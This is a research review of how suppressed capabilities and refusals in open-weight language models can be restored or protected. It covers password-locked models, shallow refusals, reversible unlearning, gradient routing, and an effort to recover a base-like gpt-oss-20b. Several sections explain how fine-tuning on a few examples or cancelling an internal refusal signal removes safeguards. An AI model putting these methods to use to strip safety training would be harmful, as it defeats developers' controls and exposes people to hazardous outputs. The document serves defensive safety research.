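The suppressed models looked exactly like the control at the start but recovered faster. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps because a plot twist is not very hard to learn. Latent capability gives a user a head start, which matters more when the skill takes longer to learn from scratch.

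### Abilities locked behind a password

Teaching a model to program from scratch would take far longer than restoring a suppressed ability to program. In their 2024 paper *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid programming and other skills in models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to answer well if the request contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a weaker model. They knew the skills were in the weights because the password still worked.

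They then tried to recover the skills without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good answer often restored most of the hidden performance. A single example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have got the model to use a skill it already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

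Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on some subjects often unlocked subjects that the researchers had locked with different passwords. A user may therefore not need examples of the exact capability that a developer suppressed to recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding the locked model for correct answers without showing it any. This worked when the model sometimes answered correctly by itself. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward. It failed completely when the locked model had learned to produce random text.

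Locks added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove, so the researchers also trained 18-million-parameter networks with the lock from the start. These took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small. Suppressing the capability earlier therefore helped somewhat in this experiment, but it did not make the lock secure.

### Refusals that cover only the first few words

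Refusal training in the chat models of 2023 and 2024 often changed mainly the first few words of a reply. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the same requests, but when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 percent. A model trained on enough ordinary text can already complete a sentence that starts this way, so safety training needs to teach little more than the opening.

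To see why this is enough, write a harmful answer as a series of tokens *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The probability that the model gives the whole answer is

*p*(*h* | *x*) = *p*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*h*₂, *h*₃, … | *x*, *h*₁)

The probability that a model gives an answer is the probability that it starts the answer times the probability that it finishes once started. If training reduces the first probability to zero, the model never gives the answer on its own, even if it would always finish one that had been started for it. "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared chat models with their base models and found that their token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens. Given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 57 percent of the time.

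Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example replies do not write ones that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores replies that the model generates, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model almost never generates the later part of a harmful answer.

Thin refusals are also easy to train away. Six training steps on a small set of harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Training on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals too. Fine-tuning on summaries of everyday conversations raised the Llama model's rate to 23.4 percent, though it hardly changed a Gemma model's.

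Qi and colleagues tried to make refusals deeper by adding training examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The share of replies that continued harmfully after 40 harmful tokens fell from 57 to 4.5 percent, with little loss of general quality, but the model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. They also devised a fine-tuning objective that strongly penalizes changes to the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6 percent with this objective and 88.9 percent with the ordinary one. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose that penalty, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't, because users choose the objective.

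Later work has made refusals extend deeper into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages. Averaged over three models, this method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. The training makes a model harder to manipulate through its prompt, but it still works by changing output probabilities.

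*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a model writes a harmful reply, its internal signs of recognising the harm become clearer, yet it keeps writing. Those signs are strongest at the special tokens that mark the start of a model's turn and weak in the text of the reply. The model therefore seems to fail at connecting that recognition to its next word, and both the recognition and the harmful knowledge are still in the weights.

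### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. A typical method lowers the probability of correct answers about the forbidden subject, while a second term in the training objective preserves performance on everything else. Another method, RMU, scrambles the network's internal activations when it processes hazardous text. After either method, a low score on questions about the subject could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer uses it.

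Retraining a model on the forbidden facts can't show whether unlearning removed them or only suppressed them, since the retraining might teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If it could answer those questions, the facts must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

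They report the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three unlearning methods tested. If the original model scored 90 percent, the unlearned one would score at least 79 percent after retraining. Guessing among four options would already give a recovery rate of about 28 percent in that case, but 88 percent is far higher. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates even when RMU was made strong enough to badly damage the model's other knowledge.

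The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning just before the unlearning. For these, two of the three methods gave recovery rates below 35 percent, close to guessing. Facts learned briefly and late may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. A developer who tests an unlearning method on newly taught facts could greatly overestimate how well it removes older ones.

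Many evaluations still rely on a model's outputs. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that evaluations of methods that alter the weights generally assume a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. Methods that intervene only while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged, may also leave the underlying knowledge intact, and a user can switch them off as easily as a filter.

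The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning techniques meant to make models resist harmful modification. One person could write that many examples by hand, so the need for data offers little protection, though recovering the capability also takes skill and hardware.

### Training against tampering

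Ordinary training does not account for what happens to a model after release, but a developer can try to design training that does. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a well-known method for this, called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the safeguard away and adjusts the weights to make the attempt fail. The paper presents TAR as the first method to withstand its developers' own rigorous tests.

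It has done poorly in tests by other researchers. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, one of them TAR. For each combination of model and attack, the study tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model's worst result scored above 0.74 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

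The search over settings probably explains much of the disagreement. A defence can resist the fine-tuning that its developer simulates and still fail when someone trains a little faster or on different data. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when others test them.

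Some defences wear off even under harmless fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. The paper left out TAR because it is resource-intensive and delicate, and had damaged fluency and unrelated abilities in earlier tests. By contrast, the paper's own 6.9-billion-parameter models, which were pretrained on little hazardous biology, resisted 10,000 steps of training on such material.

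### Copying the behaviour into a new network

In the experiment with English and Korean, the randomly initialised network learned the desired outputs without inheriting the Korean. This suggests another solution, in which a developer suppresses a capability in one model and then trains a new model to copy the first model. Developers already use this kind of copying, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper models.

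Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, and each time the new network relearned the capability more slowly than the model it had copied, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never learned it. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked on the original model. In arithmetic, RMU left that model with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division. Another method left it with 80 percent on the first pair and 1.3 percent on the second, and the network copied from that version resisted relearning better.

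Training a whole new network is expensive, so they also developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × suppressed weights + *α* × *β* × random numbers

Here *β* sets the size of the random numbers, and *α* ranges from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which replaces them entirely. Larger values of *α* destroy more of the latent capability, but the repair then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

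This is the most promising method because it replaces the weights that held the capability. A developer who publishes only the new network has in effect withheld the old one. But for a large model, the method saves only a modest amount of computation. If the same ratio applied to gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, the process would take roughly 1.3 to 1.7 million more. Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the experiments covered only models of up to 500 million parameters and up to 500 steps of retraining.

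### Sealing the paths that relearning uses

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, start from the gap in the training objective. Fine-tuning moves the weights along a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would most quickly reduce the error. They show that, for a small step of size *η*, the gain in the forbidden capability is at most about

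*η* × *L* × ‖*g*‖

In this formula, *L* limits how sharply the capability can change as the weights change, and ‖*g*‖ is the size of the part of the gradient that affects the capability. Unlearning lowers the capability's current score but does not limit ‖*g*‖.

Their method tries to make *g* small. Many language models pass signals through units whose output barely changes when their input is strongly negative, so little of the gradient gets through. The developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to see which units become more active, then trains the original to keep those units' inputs strongly negative.

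The gains so far are narrow. In a test of hazardous biology on a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy after 125 steps of retraining was 65.4 percent with no defence, 34.1 percent with sealing, and 34.8 percent with RMU, an older method. The test lasted only 150 steps, compared with the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used. In a test of whether models could learn new facts about invented authors, sealing gave the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, no protection against learning facts that the developer had not used to prepare the defence. The sealed model scored 92.9 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for the undefended version.

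The suppression is also incomplete. In a smaller model, the selected units still responded to forbidden material about three-quarters as strongly as before. Li and colleagues have identified an omission in earlier objectives, but their method does not yet fix it for the users who matter most, who will train on their own data for as long as they need to.

### Hiding the refusal mechanism

Some tools remove refusals without any training. They find an internal signal that distinguishes requests the model would refuse from ones it would answer, and cancel it. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) add a strong false signal to the weights to try to make these tools cancel that instead, leaving the real refusal mechanism working. Preparing the defence takes about two minutes on one processor, far less than retraining the model.

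After the standard form of removal, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 1.8 percent of harmful requests with the decoy, compared with 85 percent without it. With the decoy in place, an automated tool that searches for a better way to edit the weights succeeded 18 percent of the time, down from 88.7 percent. Attempts adapted to the decoy succeeded up to 65 percent of the time, slightly more than the 58 percent against the best defence that requires retraining.

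These figures exclude fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that nobody has the original model without the decoy, so a developer could not use the method to protect a model it had already published. Within those limits, the method takes few resources and may stop people who rely on ready-made tools, at least until someone updates the tools, but it leaves the knowledge the model refuses to share unchanged.

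### Where the evidence is weaker

Most of these experiments used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the ones with the best controls used much smaller models. Researchers can afford to train a small model twice, with and without a capability, which is the clearest way to tell whether a model is recovering the capability or learning it afresh. Nobody does this routinely for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Knowledge might be harder to remove from larger models if they store it more redundantly, or easier if they store it more separately from other knowledge.

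The tasks are narrow too. Counting letters, recalling dates and refusing a request are easier to define than planning an experiment or finding a flaw in software. Deeb and Roger say their test does not cover capabilities such as programming, because practice on one programming problem helps with the next. If a model retrained on half the problems then solved the other half, a researcher could not tell whether the skill had stayed in the weights or been learned again.

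Refusal tests have a different limitation, which is that they show whether a model complies but not whether it has dangerous knowledge. Hossain and colleagues warn that some heavily altered models look harmful by this measure although they have lost much of their general ability. Even an undamaged model can give a confident but useless answer, because removing its refusals reveals whatever it learned in pretraining, which may be very little.

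The pattern is least reliable for capabilities that were weak before suppression. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the hidden tasks well, and they warn that hidden capabilities in real models may be less prominent and so harder to bring out. In the letter-counting experiments, higher learning rates sometimes changed the original skill as well as how the network used it.

A developer whose model has a borderline capability therefore can't assume that suppression has either removed it or left it intact. If the model could barely do the task before suppression, restoring the capability may mostly require ordinary training, which would take about as much effort with a model that had never learned the task.

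## Training a model so that hazardous knowledge can be removed

A developer can train a model to store most of its hazardous knowledge in specific parameters, then omit those parameters from the public release and keep the full model for its own use. The developer then doesn't need to search a finished model for that knowledge. In experiments on small models, this method has worked about as well as filtering hazardous text out of the training data, and better when the developer failed to recognise some of that text. No major developer appears to have released a model made this way.

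### Gradient routing step by step

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed the method that most later work builds on. In ordinary training, each example adjusts all the parameters that contributed to the prediction. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on what the example is about. To remove a subject such as virology, the developer takes four steps:

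1. Label the training text that teaches the subject, usually with an automatic classifier.
2. Choose the removable parameters, either by reserving a small part of each layer or by adding new neurons.
3. Train the model on all the text, but let labelled text adjust only the removable parameters. The shared parameters still help to predict labelled text, but do not learn from it.
4. Delete the removable parameters. If this harms general ability, train the rest briefly on harmless text.

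The update rule for parameter *θ*ᵢ on example *x* is

*θ*ᵢ ← *θ*ᵢ − *η* × *m*ᵢ(*x*) × ∂*L*(*x*)/∂*θ*ᵢ

Here *L* is the prediction error, the last term is the rate at which the error changes with the parameter, and *η* sets the step size. The mask *m*ᵢ(*x*) is the only addition to ordinary training. For labelled text, it is 1 for removable parameters and 0 for shared ones. Cloud and colleagues apply their masks slightly earlier in the calculation, to the signals that pass backwards between layers, and also allow values other than 0 and 1. Later researchers masked the parameters directly, as in this formula.

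### An example with two weights

Suppose a tiny model answers one hazardous question by adding a shared weight *s* and a removable weight *r*. The correct answer is 8, and both weights start at 0.

answer = *s* + *r*

*L* = ½ × (answer − 8)²

The error changes with each weight at the rate (answer − 8), which is −8 at the start. With *η* = 0.5, one step of ordinary training raises both weights by 4. The model now answers 8, but deleting *r* leaves *s* = 4, which is half of what the model learned.

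With gradient routing, the mask holds *s* at 0 while three labelled examples raise *r* to 4, then 6, then 7. Deleting *r* now leaves only *s*, which is still 0.

Next, suppose the classifier misses a fourth example on the same subject, so that example trains both weights. The model's output is already 7, so each weight rises by only 0.5, and deleting *r* leaves *s* = 0.5. If the developer had discarded the three labelled examples and trained only *s* on the missed one, *s* would be 4. The removable part already predicts the missed text fairly well, which leaves little error for the shared part to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

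Absorption depends on the removable part learning first. If the missed example had come at the start, *s* would have risen to 4. The labelled examples would not have lowered it, because masking keeps new knowledge out of the shared weights but does not erase knowledge already in them.

### First tests on language models

Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They used gradient routing to try to confine what the model learned from those stories to a set of neurons they could delete. After deleting the neurons, they retrained the model on 64 forest stories to see how much of its ability with such stories returned. When every forest story was labelled, filtering them out of the training data resisted retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering. But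 gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

They then tried a model with 700 million parameters, routing only 20 tokens related to virology, such as those for "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the removable neurons damaged the whole model, raising its error more on general web text than on hazardous biology. A short round of general training repaired most of the damage. After further training on two hazardous biology texts, the error on that subject was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for general text. The gap hardly changed when they left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But two texts are a very weak test of resistance to retraining.

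### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the damage to general ability with a version called selective gradient masking, which masks the parameters directly in every layer. It also switches off the removable parameters while the model trains on clearly harmless text, so the shared parameters learn to work without them. Training on text that the classifier cannot confidently label updates all the parameters.

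To measure leakage into the shared parameters, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. The removable part was small, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it:

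leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has 100 percent leakage by this definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. The training method's leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though even the largest model is tiny.

A second experiment used a real classifier's labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and routed the articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text, though articles on other subjects also contain some biology. At the same level of general ability, masking removed more biology than either of two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Masking needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach a given level of general ability.

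They then retrained each model until it predicted biology as well as one that had seen everything.

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and recovery after masking took about two-thirds of that amount. Some of this resistance probably comes from the masked model being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early to match the masked model's general ability, masking's advantage over the simpler filter disappeared in the later stages of retraining. Masking therefore seems about as durable as filtering, and far more durable than RMU.

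### Separate modules for separate subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends the idea to several subjects. Its 800-million-parameter model has a separate 49-million-parameter module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialised code. A developer can delete any combination of the four modules, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

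The researchers score each version by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error. When they removed the labels from half the training data, the modular model scored 0.60 on deleted subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. They suspect the modular model still scored as high as 0.60 because, in small models, most progress on any subject comes from learning how language works in general.

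With complete labels, the modules did no better than a simpler method, in which the researchers trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each hazardous subject. A developer could publish the frozen model, which was never trained on the labelled text, and withhold the add-ons. This is probably the better choice for a developer who trusts its labels. Modules are better when labels are incomplete. They are also better when trusted users need several subjects together, because combining add-ons made the model worse at all of those subjects.

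The researchers also report that modules need a fifth as much computation as filtering, but this is because they compare one training run with modules to five with filtering. A developer that wants only a public version would train just one filtered model.

Anthropic collaborated on this research, but its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that no Anthropic production model uses the method and that the company is not sure any ever will. The largest modular model had 5 billion parameters, and nobody has tested how instruction training affects the separation between its modules.

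*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. But it puts the removable parameters in add-ons to a frozen pretrained model and targets unwanted behaviour learned in later training. It therefore provides little evidence on whether a developer could separate knowledge while pretraining a model of that size.

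### Separate experts and separate memories

A developer can also separate the training data itself. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, describes a language model whose expert modules train on separate datasets and can each be included or left out. Ai2 designed it for flexible data use, but a developer could train one expert on hazardous text and withhold it. If no other part of the model had seen that text, the public version would in effect be a model trained on filtered data.

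Such a design needs accurately sorted training data. Cloud and colleagues tested an older one, DEMix, in which one expert handled the labelled forest stories and another everything else. Deleting the forest expert removed the model's knowledge of forests only when they had labelled every forest story. Otherwise, the other expert learned about forests from the unlabelled stories. The forest expert could not absorb that knowledge because only one expert worked on each story. FlexOlmo may share this weakness, depending on how its experts work together.

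Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, aim to let a model learn from all its data jointly while keeping knowledge from particular sources cleanly removable. Their models have a shared backbone and separate sets of neurons tied to particular sources of training data, and a developer can switch off any of these sets. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar idea to text that a model has memorised word for word. In a test on children's stories, switching off the memorisation neurons raised the error on repeated stories to about 66 percent of the level for a model that had not memorised them. Some of the memorised text therefore remained in the shared neurons, even though a repeated story is a much narrower target than virology.

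Other researchers keep facts out of the weights by training a model to look them up in a database. A developer could publish the model and withhold the sensitive entries. This might protect private records well, but it would be less effective for published science, because a user could write new entries from textbooks and the model would already be able to use them.

### Text that the classifier misses

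Most tests of missing labels remove labels at random, which makes absorption easy. If a classifier labels a random half of the virology papers, the removable module still trains on plenty of text like the unlabelled half. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes. One might label journal articles but miss laboratory notes or papers in Russian, and the module might then learn too little about those to absorb them.

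Some evidence suggests that absorption extends beyond the labelled text. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the token for "California" to one position in a model's internal signals, the tokens for Oregon, Colorado and Texas also became associated with that position. The virology test with 20 tokens and the Wikipedia experiment also support this. Still, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* lists label errors that depend on the content as a subject for future research.

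A developer can also choose to let some hazardous knowledge leak into the shared parameters. In the 800-million-parameter modular model, half the batches of hazardous text updated the shared parameters as well as the module. This makes the full model better at the hazardous subject but separates that knowledge less cleanly from the rest of the model. A developer who cares mainly about the public release should choose a stricter setting than one who cares mainly about trusted users.

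If the classifier labels a harmless article as hazardous, the damage is smaller than it would be with filtering, because the public model loses some of the article's information but the developer's full model keeps it.

### Dangerous answers from harmless facts

Labelling cannot catch every hazard, because some dangerous answers do not appear in any single document. A model might work one out by combining a standard laboratory technique, a property of a common chemical and a published safety warning, each from a text that no classifier should flag. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that it may be very hard to filter out enough text to stop a large model from guessing forbidden facts without also harming related abilities. The same argument applies to gradient routing.

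Results at different model sizes give some support to this worry. Larger modular models were better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones, even though the gap between modular and ordinary models on those subjects widened with size. A developer who deletes a module from a very capable model may therefore publish something more dangerous than a weaker model with nothing removed.

Cloud and colleagues reply that a developer could remove the ability to make biological weapons by routing a narrower set of knowledge that the task requires, rather than all of biology. They accept that even this may harm other abilities that depend on the same knowledge.

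Users can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting papers into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be vulnerable to this, as models trained on filtered data are. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argue that deletion would still help once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves, because a developer can monitor what users put into the prompt and because processing millions of tokens of virology takes extra computation. Developers cannot monitor prompts when people run open weights themselves. The extra computation is still needed, but it deters people less as models get better at learning from what they read.

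### Deciding before training

A developer has to choose the subjects, the labels and the size of the removable part before it knows what the finished model can do. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* points out that a measure built into a large pretraining run has to work the first time, because experiments on smaller models are not perfectly informative. Cloud and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to which text, neurons and mask values they chose.

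Reserving modules for many subjects makes a developer less likely to overlook a hazardous one. In a small model trained on children's stories, increasing the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 only modestly increased how much of each topic remained after removal. If the developer reserves a module unnecessarily, it can publish that module later, which it could not do if it had filtered the data instead.

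Jin and colleagues avoid the early decision by adding their removable experts after pretraining. But by then the shared parameters already contain the hazardous knowledge, and deleting the experts from Qwen3.5 lowered its score on hazardous biology only to 62.9 percent. They also had to use RMU to reach 32.4 percent.

They then fine-tuned several versions on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life sciences.

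| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The same, with the experts reattached for fine-tuning and deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Reattaching the experts works because they absorb much of the biology that returns during fine-tuning. A developer should therefore finish its own instruction training before deleting the experts. But someone who downloads the model does not have the experts, so the 63.0 percent score is a better guide to what could happen after release. That is well below the original score, but the model was trained only on harmless text, and training it on hazardous biology would probably recover more.

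### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi tested a rival approach that leaves nothing to delete after training. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the filtered text for one step that increased the model's error on medical documents.

In a model with about 1 billion parameters, this made the subject much harder to restore than filtering alone. The suppressed model had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, while the filtered one needed 0.10 million. The gap grew with model size. The suppressed model needed about 3 times as much text as the filtered one at the smallest size and 20 times as much at the largest. General ability fell little, although performance in biology fell somewhat more than under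 filtering.

The text is still only about as long as 15 to 20 books. Anyone could collect that much published medicine, though perhaps not that much detailed writing about weapons. The developer also lacks the full model that gradient routing would have provided, so it would need to train a separate model to serve hospitals or vetted laboratories.

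## Publishing only the post-trained checkpoint and keeping the base model

A developer has to plan removable modules before pretraining starts. Once a model is finished, a much easier option is to publish the version saved after instruction and safety training and keep the base model private. The published weights are a modified copy of the base model's weights, so this only resembles withholding, in that the developer keeps a complete set of weights to itself.

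### A modified copy of the missing weights

When Kyutai left out its speaker encoder, the download contained no version of the encoder's parameters. A base model normally has a counterpart in the published file for every one of its parameters:

published weight = base weight + change made in post-training

Each published weight is the sum of a base weight and the change fine-tuning made to it. A published weight of 0.30 could be a base weight of 0.29 plus 0.01, or a base weight of 0.32 minus 0.02, so a user can't work out the base weight. But if the changes are small, the published weight is a good estimate of it. Most users don't need the base weights anyway, because fine-tuning usually leaves the base model's knowledge in place.

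Exact recovery of the base model is even less likely for gpt-oss, because OpenAI rounded more than 90 percent of the parameters to about 4.25 bits each during post-training. If the base model used more precise numbers, as is usual, even someone who knew every other change OpenAI made could not restore the precision lost in rounding.

### Who keeps the base model and who publishes it

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Their model card describes both pretraining and post-training, but it offers no base model and gives no reason for the omission. Turing Post (2025), an AI newsletter, noted that OpenAI had released only the final, safety-trained versions.

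Alibaba's Qwen team was more selective in April 2025. It released eight Qwen3 models with base versions of six, withholding those of the 32-billion-parameter model and the largest, which has 235 billion parameters. Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025), an analysis from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, initially praised the release for including base models, then added a correction about the two missing ones several days later.

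The team seems to have done the same with later models. In a discussion on Qwen's page for a 2026 model, users report that Qwen released a base version of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 but not of the 27-billion-parameter one. In *No base model*, ricardo-rei asked for the base version of Qwen3-Next. Another user replied that Qwen was advertising this base model as better than the base version of Qwen3-32B, so Qwen was comparing two models that outsiders could not download.

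Meta's file list for Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August 2026, labels the main download "Base model", which could mislead a reviewer. The label apparently refers to the full-precision weights, as opposed to the compressed versions in the same list. Hugging Face's guide shows the model in this download following chat instructions, calling tools and reasoning at adjustable levels, so it has clearly had post-training. Neither page mentions a version saved before that training.

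The word "base" is also ambiguous for models that have not had full post-training. Interconnects explains that many developers now add instruction and reasoning examples late in pretraining, in a stage called mid-training. A researcher who wanted a clean starting point had to ask Qwen publicly whether the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model had already had this kind of training.

Arcee AI, an American start-up, avoided the ambiguity by publishing three checkpoints of its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large model. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates the first release to 27 January 2026. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* describes one checkpoint saved after 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data, another after the full 17 trillion tokens and mid-training, and a third lightly post-trained for chat.

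Ai2 goes further by releasing every training stage, checkpoint and data point for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter language models presented in *Olmo 3* (2025). InfoQ (2025) quotes Ai2 as saying that people need to see more than the final result to modify and improve a model.

### Why a developer might keep it

OpenAI's model card gives no reason for withholding the base models, and Qwen gave no explanation when users repeatedly asked on its pages, so any account of their motives is an inference. Turing Post infers that OpenAI was protecting its intellectual property.

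Competition could explain Qwen's choices. A base model is a flexible starting point for a rival's product, and Interconnects expected other groups to apply their own post-training to the Qwen3 base models. The two base models that Qwen withheld belong to its strongest models, the only ones that went through its full post-training process. The smaller models learned largely from the larger models' outputs. A rival with both the base and post-trained versions of a top model could measure what Qwen's full process had added. OpenAI may have had a similar concern, since it trained gpt-oss with techniques like those behind o3, one of its commercial models.

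Even if a developer keeps the base model, rivals can imitate the published one by training their own models on its answers. Interconnects suggests that Qwen may have trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, another open-weight model, because Qwen's reasoning and R1's both tend to begin with "Okay". The Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss and Qwen3 also lets rivals build products directly on the post-trained weights.

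Safety is another plausible motive. OpenAI describes safety as foundational to its approach to open models, and a base model has no refusal training. But safety explains Qwen's choices less well, because Qwen published six other base models, including one with 30 billion parameters. It might have judged only its strongest models too risky to release without refusal training, but it has not said so.

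### The attempt to turn gpt-oss-20b back

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version that continues text as a base model does. To make it, he trained parameters equal to about 0.3 percent of the model's total. VentureBeat (2025) reports that Morris's version gave instructions the original would refuse to give and reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried.

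jxm's model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base* gives an example of the new behaviour. When a user types "What is the capital of France?", the model adds more quiz questions, such as who wrote Harry Potter, instead of answering. That is a reasonable continuation of a web page, where such a question often belongs to a list.

Morris told critics that he had recovered the base model's distribution, roughly the probabilities it gives to possible next words, "with some error". He does not claim to have recovered OpenAI's original weights. Networks with nearly identical outputs can have different weights and retain different abilities, as the experiment with English and Korean showed.

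The weights of Morris's model are in fact almost certainly different from the original ones:

Morris's model = base model + OpenAI's changes + Morris's changes

Morris's changes would recover the base model only if they cancelled OpenAI's in every parameter. But he left most of the network exactly as OpenAI had published it, so any changes OpenAI had made there remain. The model's behaviour is consistent with this, as VentureBeat reports that it sometimes still acts like a polite assistant when the text looks like a dialogue, and can still reason in the original chat format, though less well.

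Outsiders also cannot measure how large the "error" is, because they would need the real base model for comparison. Even if a model writes natural-looking web text, OpenAI's base model might continue the same prompts differently, because its pretraining data emphasised science, programming and general knowledge.

The book passages are better evidence of what the published weights contain. The model probably memorised them in pretraining, since so little extra training is unlikely to have taught it the wording of three books. Six excerpts are a small sample, but *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes the same pattern on a larger scale. By its measure, GPT-4o reproduced less than a tenth of *Sapiens* and of *The Handmaid's Tale* before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it and two other models each reproduced at least half of both.

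Another group did something similar with Qwen3-32B to keep Qwen's writing style out of its later work. A user on Qwen's page quotes the group's explanation that Qwen had published no base version, so the group gave the model additional pretraining to restore a "pre-training style" base as far as possible.

### What the developer gains

A developer that withholds the base model avoids publishing a version without refusals on the first day. Anyone who wants one must make it or wait for someone else to. For gpt-oss-20b, the wait was less than two weeks. Morris made one with extra training that took well under 1 percent of the processor time OpenAI reports for the original. He released it under a licence that allows commercial use, so later users didn't need the skill to make their own.

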